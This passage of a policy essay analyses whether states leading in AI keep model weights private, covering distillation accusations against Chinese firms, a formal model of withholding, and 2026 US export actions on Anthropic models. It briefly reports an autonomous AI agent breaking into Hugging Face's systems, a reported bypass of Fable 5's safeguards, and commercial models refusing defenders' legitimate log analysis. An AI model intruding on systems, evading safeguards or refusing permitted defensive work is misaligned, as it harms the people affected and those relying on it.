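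This view is also easy to fit to any outcome, since almost every developer publishes something and keeps something back. To be useful, it has to rule out some outcomes. It would be wrong about DeepSeek if the company reached the frontier and kept publishing each flagship in full at launch, even if its committee had approved every one. It would also be wrong if a Chinese leader stopped publishing large models altogether, or published them only once they were too outdated to be in demand.

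### What a state gains from a tier it does not run

A government may be content to let companies manage tiered release. Foreign developers still get a good free model, so the country keeps whatever influence that brings, while the newest abilities stay at home for a few more months. M4's Cyber edition gives Chinese institutions flaw-finding tools that foreigners will not have, and Beijing did not need to pass a law for this to happen.

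Beijing also avoids the blame if a company in Hangzhou decides on safety grounds to delay a model, and its diplomats can keep contrasting Chinese openness with American controls. Liu Wei of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications told *Global Times* that the new restrictions were "not an abandonment of open sourcing, but stricter release thresholds for frontier systems". A foreign government would find such thresholds harder to object to than an export ban.

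The companies are also building review procedures that the state could later use. DeepSeek now has a set of tests, a committee that can block a release, and separate approvals for weights. An official who wanted more control could ask to see the test results, suggest a committee member or insist on a particular red line. This would be quicker than creating a licensing system and harder for outsiders to see, although China's draft export rules suggest that Beijing also wants to set its own thresholds.

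But a company's tiers restrict releases only for the risks the company chose to include. DeepSeek's four risk areas all concern harm, not economic or military advantage. Suppose DeepSeek built the world's best model for designing computer chips, and it was weaker than existing open models at hacking, biology, manipulation and escaping control. It would be L1 in every area, and DeepSeek could publish it after an ordinary safety assessment. A government that wanted to keep its lead would have to stop that release itself.

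## Does releasing the weights give the lead away?

The four views disagree about whether a country loses its lead by publishing its best model, whether a government steps in when its companies are ahead, whether it tightens its rules as its companies approach the frontier, and whether states that led in other technologies followed a pattern. Much depends on the first of these, because a government has little reason to stop a release that gives nothing important away.

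### What a rival gets from the weights

A rival that downloads the weights can run as many copies of the model as its chips allow, on a closed network, without an account or the maker's filters. When a company publishes the best model in the world, its rivals have an equally good model the same day.

Releasing the weights also gives a rival a model to train further. Luong counted more than 100,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face by March 2026, and a foreign laboratory or army can adapt a model in private. How much this helps depends on how good the rival's own models already are. Chinese military researchers adapted a Llama model released in early 2023, but Just Security argued in 2024 that its use was no threat because China by then had many strong models of its own.

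Weights also give some hints about method, because the files show the model's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers, but not the training data or the order of the training steps. Developers disclose much more in their papers, and they decide separately whether to publish those. ByteDance keeps its leading model closed, yet Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* lists it among the Chinese organisations that wrote most of the site's most popular papers. A government that wanted to protect methods would have to restrict papers as well as weights.

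The download doesn't include chips, training data, engineers or the next model. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in 2026 that data should count as almost half the model, according to Wu's translation in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (2026). He also said that half of the company's core researchers were labelling data (preparing and marking the examples a model learns from). In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, he explains that time, rather than money, limited this work, because OpenAI and Anthropic had started earlier. A rival with the weights gets what the model learned from such examples, but it still needs its own examples to train a better model.

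The more of the research AI does, the more a company gives away when it publishes a model. Liang said that DeepSeek wants its models to be useful to DeepSeek first, because that helps it develop the next version faster. Anyone who downloads such a model gets the same help. This weakens the usual reassurance that a rival is always a step behind because the company is already working on its next model when it publishes the current one.

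### Liang Wenfeng's argument

Liang made the best-known argument that a developer loses little by publishing its models. He was speaking to investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which closed in May 2026, and a transcript of the meeting leaked in July. The Low Down warns that Liang has not confirmed the recording. But according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, the state-owned outlet Yicai also reported from a transcript that DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open. Liang was also reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round.

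In Wu's translation, Liang said that even if DeepSeek told others everything, "the threshold is very high". They would find the model hard to run and much harder to run cheaply. So he was not worried about companies deploying DeepSeek's models to compete with it, and even hoped they would. He said DeepSeek publishes the same model it uses and does not keep back a better version.

DeepSeek's income gives this some support. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out that its business revenue must come from customers who pay for the API, because its licence lets companies run the models on their own machines for free. Liang suggested to the investors that this revenue might reach a few hundred million dollars in 2026. He also said the API's prices recover the cost of the equipment in about ten months. A host with less efficient software would take longer or have to charge more.

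The argument is about commercial competitors, who have to match DeepSeek's price, but a state does not. An intelligence agency looking for flaws in foreign software can pay several times what DeepSeek pays per token and still consider it cheap. Running one copy also takes little hardware by a large state's standards. Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which is too many for a small hospital. But Huawei allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek alone, according to ChinaTalk. On a simple count, that would be enough for 250 such clusters, or about 60 if four Huawei chips do the work of one from Nvidia, as Liang claimed.

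The United States has far more computing power than that. Liang said Chinese AI was one to two years behind America's and used a twentieth of the computing power. So if a Chinese company took the lead and published its best model, the barrier he describes would keep out small firms and poor countries but not the United States, the rival Beijing would most want to keep out. American companies could probably run more copies of the model than Chinese ones.

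If an American company published the leading model, China would gain less than America would from a Chinese release, because China could not run the model on the same scale. Releasing a model gives away most of a lead that comes from better methods or data, at least for that generation of models, but a lead in chips partly survives. As long as China is short of chips, any lead it gains is likely to come from methods or data.

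### How closed models leak

A competitor can copy some of a model's skills even when the weights are private. It can distil the model by sending it questions through the API, throwing out the bad answers and training its own model on the rest.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on using US models to train Chinese ones. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and put together 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to companies short of computing power because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query many times.

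Armies can also train their own systems on the outputs of closed models. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes papers and patents in which Chinese military researchers did this with closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Restricting Llama, as some in Congress wanted in 2024, would not have stopped them.

Distillation copies only selected skills from a model, and the student model still needs chips for its own training. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely on it too heavily could end up waiting for others to make breakthroughs. The maker of a closed model can also block accounts, limit how much each customer uses, and hide the model's reasoning. A rival that has the weights faces none of these restrictions and can generate as many answers as its computing power allows.

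### The American accusation

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies wrote in a joint advisory that the six had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly sent their requests through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries called transfer stations, which hid the requests' origin. They allegedly also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

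The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence. A large model learns from trillions of tokens, so billions of distilled tokens are a small share of its training data. They could still matter a lot, because examples of expert reasoning are far more useful for training than ordinary web text. Measuring their effect would require training the same model with and without them, and the agencies reported no such comparison.

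The agencies listed GPT-5 among the 12 American models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later updates to the two models, but DeepSeek couldn't have used GPT-5 to train the original R1, which did most to convince the world that the gap had narrowed.

The accusation against Moonshot matters more for judging whether closing a model is worthwhile. The agencies wrote that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. By Raschka's figures, Fable 5 came out in early June 2026, and Moonshot unveiled K3 in mid-July. If the accusation and the dates are right, Moonshot was training K3 on data from one of the best closed models in the world within about five weeks of that model's release, although the data can have shaped only the later part of K3's training.

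Beijing gave its known answer before the advisory, at talks in Chengdu in July, where American officials warned that some of this activity could amount to intellectual property theft. According to an American official who spoke to Reuters, the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but promised nothing specific. Distillation is legal and common elsewhere, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to train competitors. Reuters found Chinese government documents that encouraged distillation, but none that told companies to distil American models.

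An American official told Reuters, according to AsiaOne, that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Luong gives much of the credit for the narrowing to open release, which lets Chinese labs build on each other's work despite having fewer chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies' advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much of China's AI sector depends on distillation.

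The second account seems more likely, because distillation doesn't explain the architecture work that others have copied from DeepSeek, and many companies in other countries had access to the same American models but did not get as close. But distillation may explain much of the last few months of catching up, which decide who leads. It also helps a company less as that company overtakes the models it learns from, so if Washington is right, a Chinese lead is less likely. If a Chinese company took the lead anyway and sold access to its model, American companies could distil that model even if the weights stayed private.

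### A model of who is delayed

Since closed models leak, withholding one delays some people more than others. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a paper from July 2026 with later additions, Commey turns this into a mathematical model. A laboratory has a model that is useful for both attack and defence. Three groups want it:

- sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, who can steal weights, distil the model or use a foreign one
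- opportunistic adversaries, who mostly use whatever is easy to get
- defenders, such as hospitals and the maintainers of free software, who are numerous but often short of money

The laboratory can keep control of the model, give selected defenders a head start before publishing, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with almost none. Commey compares the four policies by their net effect on society, which is the benefits of access minus the harm from attacks. Publication also brings a one-time loss because nobody can recall the weights.

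While the model stays restricted, each group looks for an adequate substitute. Sophisticated adversaries find one at a rate λ<sub>S</sub> per year and defenders at a rate λ<sub>D</sub>. The average wait is one divided by the rate, so a group with a rate of 2 waits six months on average. If ρ is the discount rate, which makes a year of access now count for more than a year of access later, then a group's total access under restriction is

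λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

Discounted access increases with λ. Restriction therefore gives sophisticated adversaries more access than defenders exactly when λ<sub>S</sub> > λ<sub>D</sub>, which is the paper's main condition. In Commey's baseline, λ<sub>S</sub> is 0.95, λ<sub>D</sub> is 0.70 and ρ is 0.35. Adversaries wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17. Under the formula, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90, so adversaries have an advantage of about two months.

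Publication helps most those who would otherwise still be waiting. If the model's usefulness to a group is q, publishing it immediately adds this much to the group's expected capability after t years:

q × e<sup>−λt</sup>

The table gives the result after one year. The baseline row assumes the model is equally useful to both groups (q = 1). The other two rows are Commey's own examples.

| Case | λ<sub>S</sub> | λ<sub>D</sub> | Release adds to adversaries | Release adds to defenders |
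|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rates | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Defenders find substitutes much faster | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Adversaries are faster, but the model is five times as useful to them | 2 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

In the baseline case, half the defenders would still lack a substitute after a year, compared with 39% of the adversaries, so publication helps defenders more. In the last row, the adversaries gain more even though they would get a substitute faster, because the model is worth so much more to them.

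Even if defenders are slower to find a substitute, publishing the model may not be the right choice for them, because it also helps opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get it. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and publishing with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. These shares are not the probabilities that each option is best. When Commey widened the range of assumptions, permanent control was best almost as often as publishing with safeguards (32.3% versus 33.4%).

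A head start works only if defenders finish their repairs before adversaries find a substitute. Commey calculates that if adversaries take three months on average, close to the measured gap between open and closed models, and defenders take two years, a one-year head start succeeds 11% of the time. An unlimited one would also succeed only about 11% of the time. With the baseline rates, where defenders need about five months and adversaries 13, the same formula gives a one-year head start a 70% chance. Speeding up the repairs can therefore do more good than holding the model back for longer.

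### When withholding hurts defenders more

Withholding a model delays defenders more than adversaries when the adversaries have their own laboratories, stolen files or hidden accounts, while the defenders keep to the provider's terms and have no other model as good. In the extreme case, a rival state already has an equally good model, so keeping yours private deprives it of nothing. Commey finds that publication is then better if the yearly gains to defenders and other users, minus the harm from extra misuse, are greater than ρ times the one-off loss.

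Restricting a model to an API can also delay defenders who have an account, because the provider's filters may block their work. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to a research model it was testing internally with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Commey, they first tried leading commercial models through APIs, but these refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on their own machines. Since an open model some months behind the frontier was good enough, the case supports having strong open models more than publishing the very best.

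The figures in Commey's model are assumptions, and nobody has measured how long different adversaries take to find substitutes. The bigger problem for a government deciding whether to protect its lead is that the calculation includes benefits to everyone, while that government would count much of what foreign companies gain as a loss, even if they use its AI models peacefully. It would therefore close its models in many cases where Commey's planner would publish them. It would also care most about one adversary, and the United States and China each have plenty of substitutes for the other's models.

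### How large a lead closing protects

In Commey's model, the rate at which a rival obtains a substitute for the leader's AI is the sum of its rates for developing one itself, stealing the leader's, distilling it and so on. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival would need 12 months on average to match the leader's AI by its own work, a rate of 1 per year, and six months by distillation, a rate of 2 per year. The total is 3 per year, so the rival waits four months on average. If the leader publishes the weights, the rival doesn't wait. Keeping them private therefore gains the leader four months, or 12 if it also stops distillation.

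The American companies have kept their weights private but sold access to most of their models. Measurements so far put the resulting lead at about three months in general ability and four to seven months in hacking. Some of that lead would remain if they published the weights, because they would still have the next model first. So three months is a fair estimate of what keeping the weights private now protects, and a country with a longer lead could protect more only if its API did not leak its models' abilities. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos shows how much a developer may have to restrict access to prevent such leaks.

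The value of three months depends on how the leader uses them. A company can earn a lot in that time, and software makers can fix the worst flaws. Armed forces usually take years to build a new technology into their weapons and training, so they would gain little from keeping a general model private for three months.

A short lead could become much more valuable if the leader uses its model to speed up its own AI research. If the private model makes the leader's research s times as fast as the rival's, then after m months the leader has gained an extra (s − 1) × m months of progress. A model that speeds up research by 10% and stays private for three months gains the leader nine days. One that doubles the speed and stays private for a year gains it another year. Publishing the weights would give the rival the same tool, and a rival with more chips could use it on a larger scale.

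A lead of about three months in general ability is a poor reason for a state to close its models, since most of that lead would soon be gone anyway. Closing them starts to protect something important when the lead is around six months to a year, provided that the lead is in methods or in AI's ability to do research, that the rival has the chips to use what it downloads, and that the leader can limit distillation. A shorter lead in a specific ability can justify closing if the rival could use that ability to do lasting damage before anyone had time to prepare. These reasons would be stronger for a Chinese government that took the lead with fewer chips, so it would have more to lose by publishing its models than Washington has today.

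## What the United States has done while in the lead

The United States has led in AI since the current race began, so its record is the only direct evidence of what a government does in that position. The record is hard to interpret because American companies closed their best models before the federal government asked them to. Keeping weights private is a tradition of the frontier laboratories, as Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. OpenAI and Meta had their own commercial and safety reasons for closing their flagship models, and no federal law required it.

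The closest thing to a test came in July 2024, when Meta published its flagship model, Llama 3.1 405B, which was about ten weeks behind the best closed model. The U.S. government did nothing to stop the release.

### Reports, rules and plans before 2026

A week after Meta's release, the Commerce Department published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a study President Biden had ordered the year before. In it, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence, be ready to act on it, and judge an open model by the danger it adds to what people can already do with closed models and other tools. Reflection later used the same reasoning to justify publishing Beam.

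The first American rule on weights came in January 2025, a week before Biden left office, as a small part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which was mostly about chips. Companies would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. That was roughly double the computing used to train the most advanced models of the time, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on LessWrong. The rule exempted every published model and any closed model weaker than the best open one, so the controls would have loosened as open models improved.

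*The Open Weight Paradox* calls the rule largely symbolic because of such exemptions. The rule would have had some effect on a company that wanted to store its weights in a foreign data centre, but none on a company that wanted to publish them. Commerce said it exempted open models because their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being.

In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department promised a replacement, but its form and timing were still unclear when Jenner & Block published *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Open weights played little part in the decision, since the rule did not restrict them.

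In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which supports open models on the grounds that they help startups and researchers and extend American influence. The plan describes the choice between open and closed release as "fundamentally up to the developer" and doesn't call for any company to publish its best model. It proposes making computing power easier for startups and academics to get, and helping small businesses that want to use open models.

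### The executive order of 2 June 2026

By the following spring the administration was more worried about hacking. It planned to sign an executive order on 21 May 2026 but postponed the ceremony over concerns that the order would make American companies less competitive. President Trump signed a revised version in private on 2 June. The revision cut the government's proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

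The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The tests do not cover biology. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

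This procedure suits a closed model, which a company can offer to more people in stages. The developer of an open model could follow it only until it published the weights.

The order also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of a model. Publication would naturally include posting weights online. But the clause only stops officials from using that section to require a licence. It doesn't limit their powers under other laws, and ten days later Commerce used one of them.

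Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They reportedly finished it in early August and declined to make it public, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the public still did not know which models the framework covered. The Next Web had reported in August that the review left out open models, but outsiders can't tell without the text whether the omission was deliberate.

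### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement applied to foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 earlier that month, and it was available to hundreds of millions of people. Mythos 5 was a successor to the hacking-capable model that Anthropic had restricted in April.

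Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had reportedly warned senior officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards and reach their full hacking abilities.

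Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes this. The company understood the method to be asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic complied with the directive but warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't judge which account is right.

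Two weeks later, in a letter of 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and the government approved its use by a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic told customers that Fable would return worldwide the next day, DW reported.

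Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order before Lutnick sent it. He said the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

Chinese competitors took advantage. On 13 June Z.ai released GLM-5.2, advertising it as a model any company could download and run regardless of borders. The next day the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Lawfare, a website on national security law, calls Z.ai's release the market's reply. Both models must have been nearly ready before Lutnick wrote his letter, so it can't be why they were built, but it gave foreign customers a good reason to want them.

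### GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. It had shown them to the government beforehand, and at the government's request it released them first to a small group of partners. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number at around 20 organisations, all of which the government had approved.

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objects to making such restrictions the long-term default because they keep the best tools from customers, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. It had agreed to them because it thought this was the surest way to a wide release within weeks. It could legally have refused, but Anthropic had lost its two best models two weeks earlier.

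OpenAI's own tests suggested that Sol, the strongest of the models, was dangerous but not extremely so. It found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI rated Sol below the "critical" level of hacking risk in its safety policy.

Critics on the left and the right concluded that the review is not really voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes it as voluntary in name only, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes it as a preapproval system that companies can't avoid.

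### How export law treats published weights

American export rules apply to technology and software that a company keeps to itself, but not to "published" material, meaning anything available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Before June 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also did not count remote use of software as an export, as long as the user received no underlying code or technology. The table shows these rules and what they would mean for AI models.

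| What somebody does | How BIS treated it before June 2026 | What this would mean for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Sends private software or technology to a foreigner | Covered, and may need a licence | A company may need a licence to share its weights with a foreign partner |
| Lets a foreigner use software on its own servers | Not an export, according to opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 | A company needs no licence to sell access through an API |
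| Posts software online for anyone to copy | Outside the rules | A company needs no licence once its weights are public |
| Posts a file that lets a machine make a gun | Covered since 2020, even though the file is public | The government could write a similar exception for weights |

Lutnick's letter departed from the second row by treating access to a hosted model as an export. Mayer Brown calls this novel and points out that Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Lawmakers would have little need for the bill if BIS already had that power. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, BIS explained in 2016 that seeing something briefly does not necessarily reveal the technology behind it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

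Oddly, the Commerce Department restricted a model that foreigners could only send questions to, under rules that would not have applied if foreigners had been able to download it.

The exemption for published material also favours the least cautious kind of release. Weights posted on a public website fall outside the rules, but a company that shares them only with vetted people, as Özcan and colleagues recommend for risky models, may need a licence to include foreign researchers.

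Nobody has tested whether Commerce could stop an American company from publishing its weights. Weights are private until the company posts them, so Commerce could argue that it may require a licence until then. The company could answer that material awaiting publication deserves the same freedom as material already published. Commerce could also rewrite the exemption for published material, as it did for gun files.

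The Constitution may be a greater obstacle. American courts rarely let the government forbid speech before publication. Vagle considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any system for licensing them include the protections that speech would need. A company would have a serious case against an order blocking release, though a judge might well keep the weights offline while the case went on.

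### If Fable 5 had been an open model

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights at launch, people in many countries would have had copies by 12 June, and the letter could have stopped only Anthropic's own service. The government could not have let Americans who run critical infrastructure use the model first, as it did with Mythos 5. It also could not have reversed its decision after 18 days, because there would have been no access to restore.

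If a narrow gap in Fable's safeguards justified withdrawing a closed model, officials would also have had a much stronger reason to stop an open one. Lutnick acted because somebody had reportedly found a way round those safeguards. Anthropic argued that such methods would stay narrow or expensive, and that it would notice attackers and shut them out. It kept customers' data for 30 days to help it catch them. None of these protections works on downloaded weights.

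With an open model, the government would have had to find its reason to object before publication, which is harder. Anthropic says that it worked with the American government, Britain's AISI and others in the weeks before the launch, and that they spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. The government still changed its mind within days of the launch. An early review of up to 30 days can't replace the power to withdraw a model, because some problems appear only when many people start using it. A government that understood this would demand a larger margin of safety from an open model, or a longer wait before its release.

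The June order also shows what governments lose by relying on closed models. Commey notes that controlled access can cause sudden losses, such as political capture or the failure of a service many people depend on. Hospitals and banks that used Fable 5 lost access to it without warning on a Friday evening.

### Whether the bills in Congress would reach open weights

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals by members of Congress to regulate frontier AI. None was law as of 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government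 evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

Publishing a model's weights is one way of releasing it, so a power to block models before release would also apply to open-weight models, unless Congress exempted them. This makes the MONITOR Act the clearest threat to an American company that wants to publish the weights of a frontier model.

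Liability would work more slowly, and would most affect developers of open models, because they can't repair a model after publishing it. If Congress also held developers responsible for copies that other people had altered, many companies would stop publishing strong models even without a ban.

None of these bills could stop a Chinese company from publishing its models, so critics can still argue that American restraint only helps China. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls for mandatory safety reviews to cover open models, and for a ban on those that fail. It quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would bind only legitimate American companies and researchers. That objection is much weaker when the best model is American and still private.

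### What the House chairmen fear and want

On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, released the fullest official American statement about open models since 2024. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) followed a seven-month investigation by that committee and the House's China committee. The investigators questioned three American companies that use Chinese models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor.

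Their evidence offers a rare look at commercial use, which download counts measure badly. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models handle about 80,000 of its exchanges with guests and hosts each day, and one of them summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months, though it could replace most of the others more easily.

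These findings support part of the influence argument, since one deeply embedded model is slow to remove. They also show the argument's limits, as Alibaba earned nothing from Airbnb and the committees accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk that users' data will reach China.

The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment. Congress was warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked, and lawmakers later had to provide $5 billion to replace it. The chairmen expect AI to be harder to remove, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products. The comparison is imperfect because DoorDash can download another model, even if fitting it into its systems takes months, while a carrier has to physically replace a mobile phone mast.

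The chairmen also fear the models' hacking abilities. According to their report, an American frontier developer found in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits by itself about as well as the April version of Mythos. The chairmen add that anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. The American developer competes with Zhipu, and building exploits is only one part of an attack. But if the finding is right, Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back kept that ability from the public for about five months, and Washington could not have extended that period. In July, Chan (2026) wrote in *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* that many people had expected China to need many months, or more than a year, to reach that level.

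The chairmen headed their first group of recommendations "Build the American Alternative". They found that no American open model offers the combination of price and performance companies want, and called for a national effort to develop models that businesses can download and adapt. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

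The two halves of this programme conflict, because an American model good enough to replace Qwen or GLM would be just as useful to hackers. The chairmen can reply, as Reflection did about Beam, that such a model would add little to the danger from models already public. That argument justifies publishing American models up to the level of the best Chinese ones, but not Fable or GPT-6.2.

### A line at the frontier, or no settled policy

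American policy may be more consistent than it looks, favouring openness below the frontier and control at it. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled only closed models stronger than the best open one. The Action Plan and the House chairmen support good American open models, but not the publication of the very best. The June interventions concerned the two leading companies' newest models.

Ergo's release is also consistent with officials objecting to abilities that few people can get yet, rather than to a fixed level of ability. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December 2026, apparently without objection from the US government, although on Raschka's scale it matches Fable 5, which the Commerce Department had forced off the market in June. Kimi K3.1 Pro was already public and scored higher, so officials had little reason to treat Ergo's abilities as scarce. The comparison is loose, since Raschka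 measures general ability and the Commerce Department was worried about hacking.

The other reading is that Washington has no settled policy. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" in which the administration intervenes case by case without explaining the rules. Much of the record supports this. The White House disclaimed mandatory licensing on 2 June, but on 12 June Commerce imposed a licence requirement on two models. Commerce consulted no other agencies and relied on a disputed interpretation of the law, then dropped the requirement without publishing a standard other companies could follow. OpenAI's restricted preview included Terra, even though it performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale.

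Politics may also have affected the government's choice of target. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security notes speculation that the government singled the company out. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials had a wider concern, though Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

The second reading better describes how Washington makes decisions, but the first describes most of the results, and a government can improvise and still favor the same outcome each time. Officials have intervened against the most capable closed models but have never stopped an American company from publishing a weaker open one. If a company announced that it would publish the best model in the world, the Commerce Department would probably contact it before the release date, regardless of what the law allowed.

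Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, and the June executive order defines dangerous models by their hacking ability. Neither rationale is based on the revenue that American companies would lose or on the value of the lead itself. The American record therefore supports the security view of why a leading state would step in more than the commercial one. It also shows when security concerns led the government to act, since Washington left Llama alone in 2024 and stepped in only once models could find and exploit software flaws by themselves.

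## What China has done as its models near the frontier

China's record is better evidence about free release than America's, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models and their government spent 2026 drafting rules while they were still a few months behind the frontier. The US government improvised its rules after two closed models had already launched. But China's record only shows how a government behaves as its companies approach the lead, and it may behave differently once they have it.

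### Manus and the July meetings

Beijing's best-known intervention of the year was to block Meta's purchase of Manus, a startup with Chinese founders that makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. Manus became famous in spring 2025 and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, according to a Chinese magazine article, *跑不了了,中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026). Within two weeks, several Chinese ministries were investigating. In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

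That order was about who owned the technology, not who could use it. It also showed that Beijing still had power over Manus after the company moved to Singapore. In early June Beijing issued broader rules, effective 1 July, on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data.

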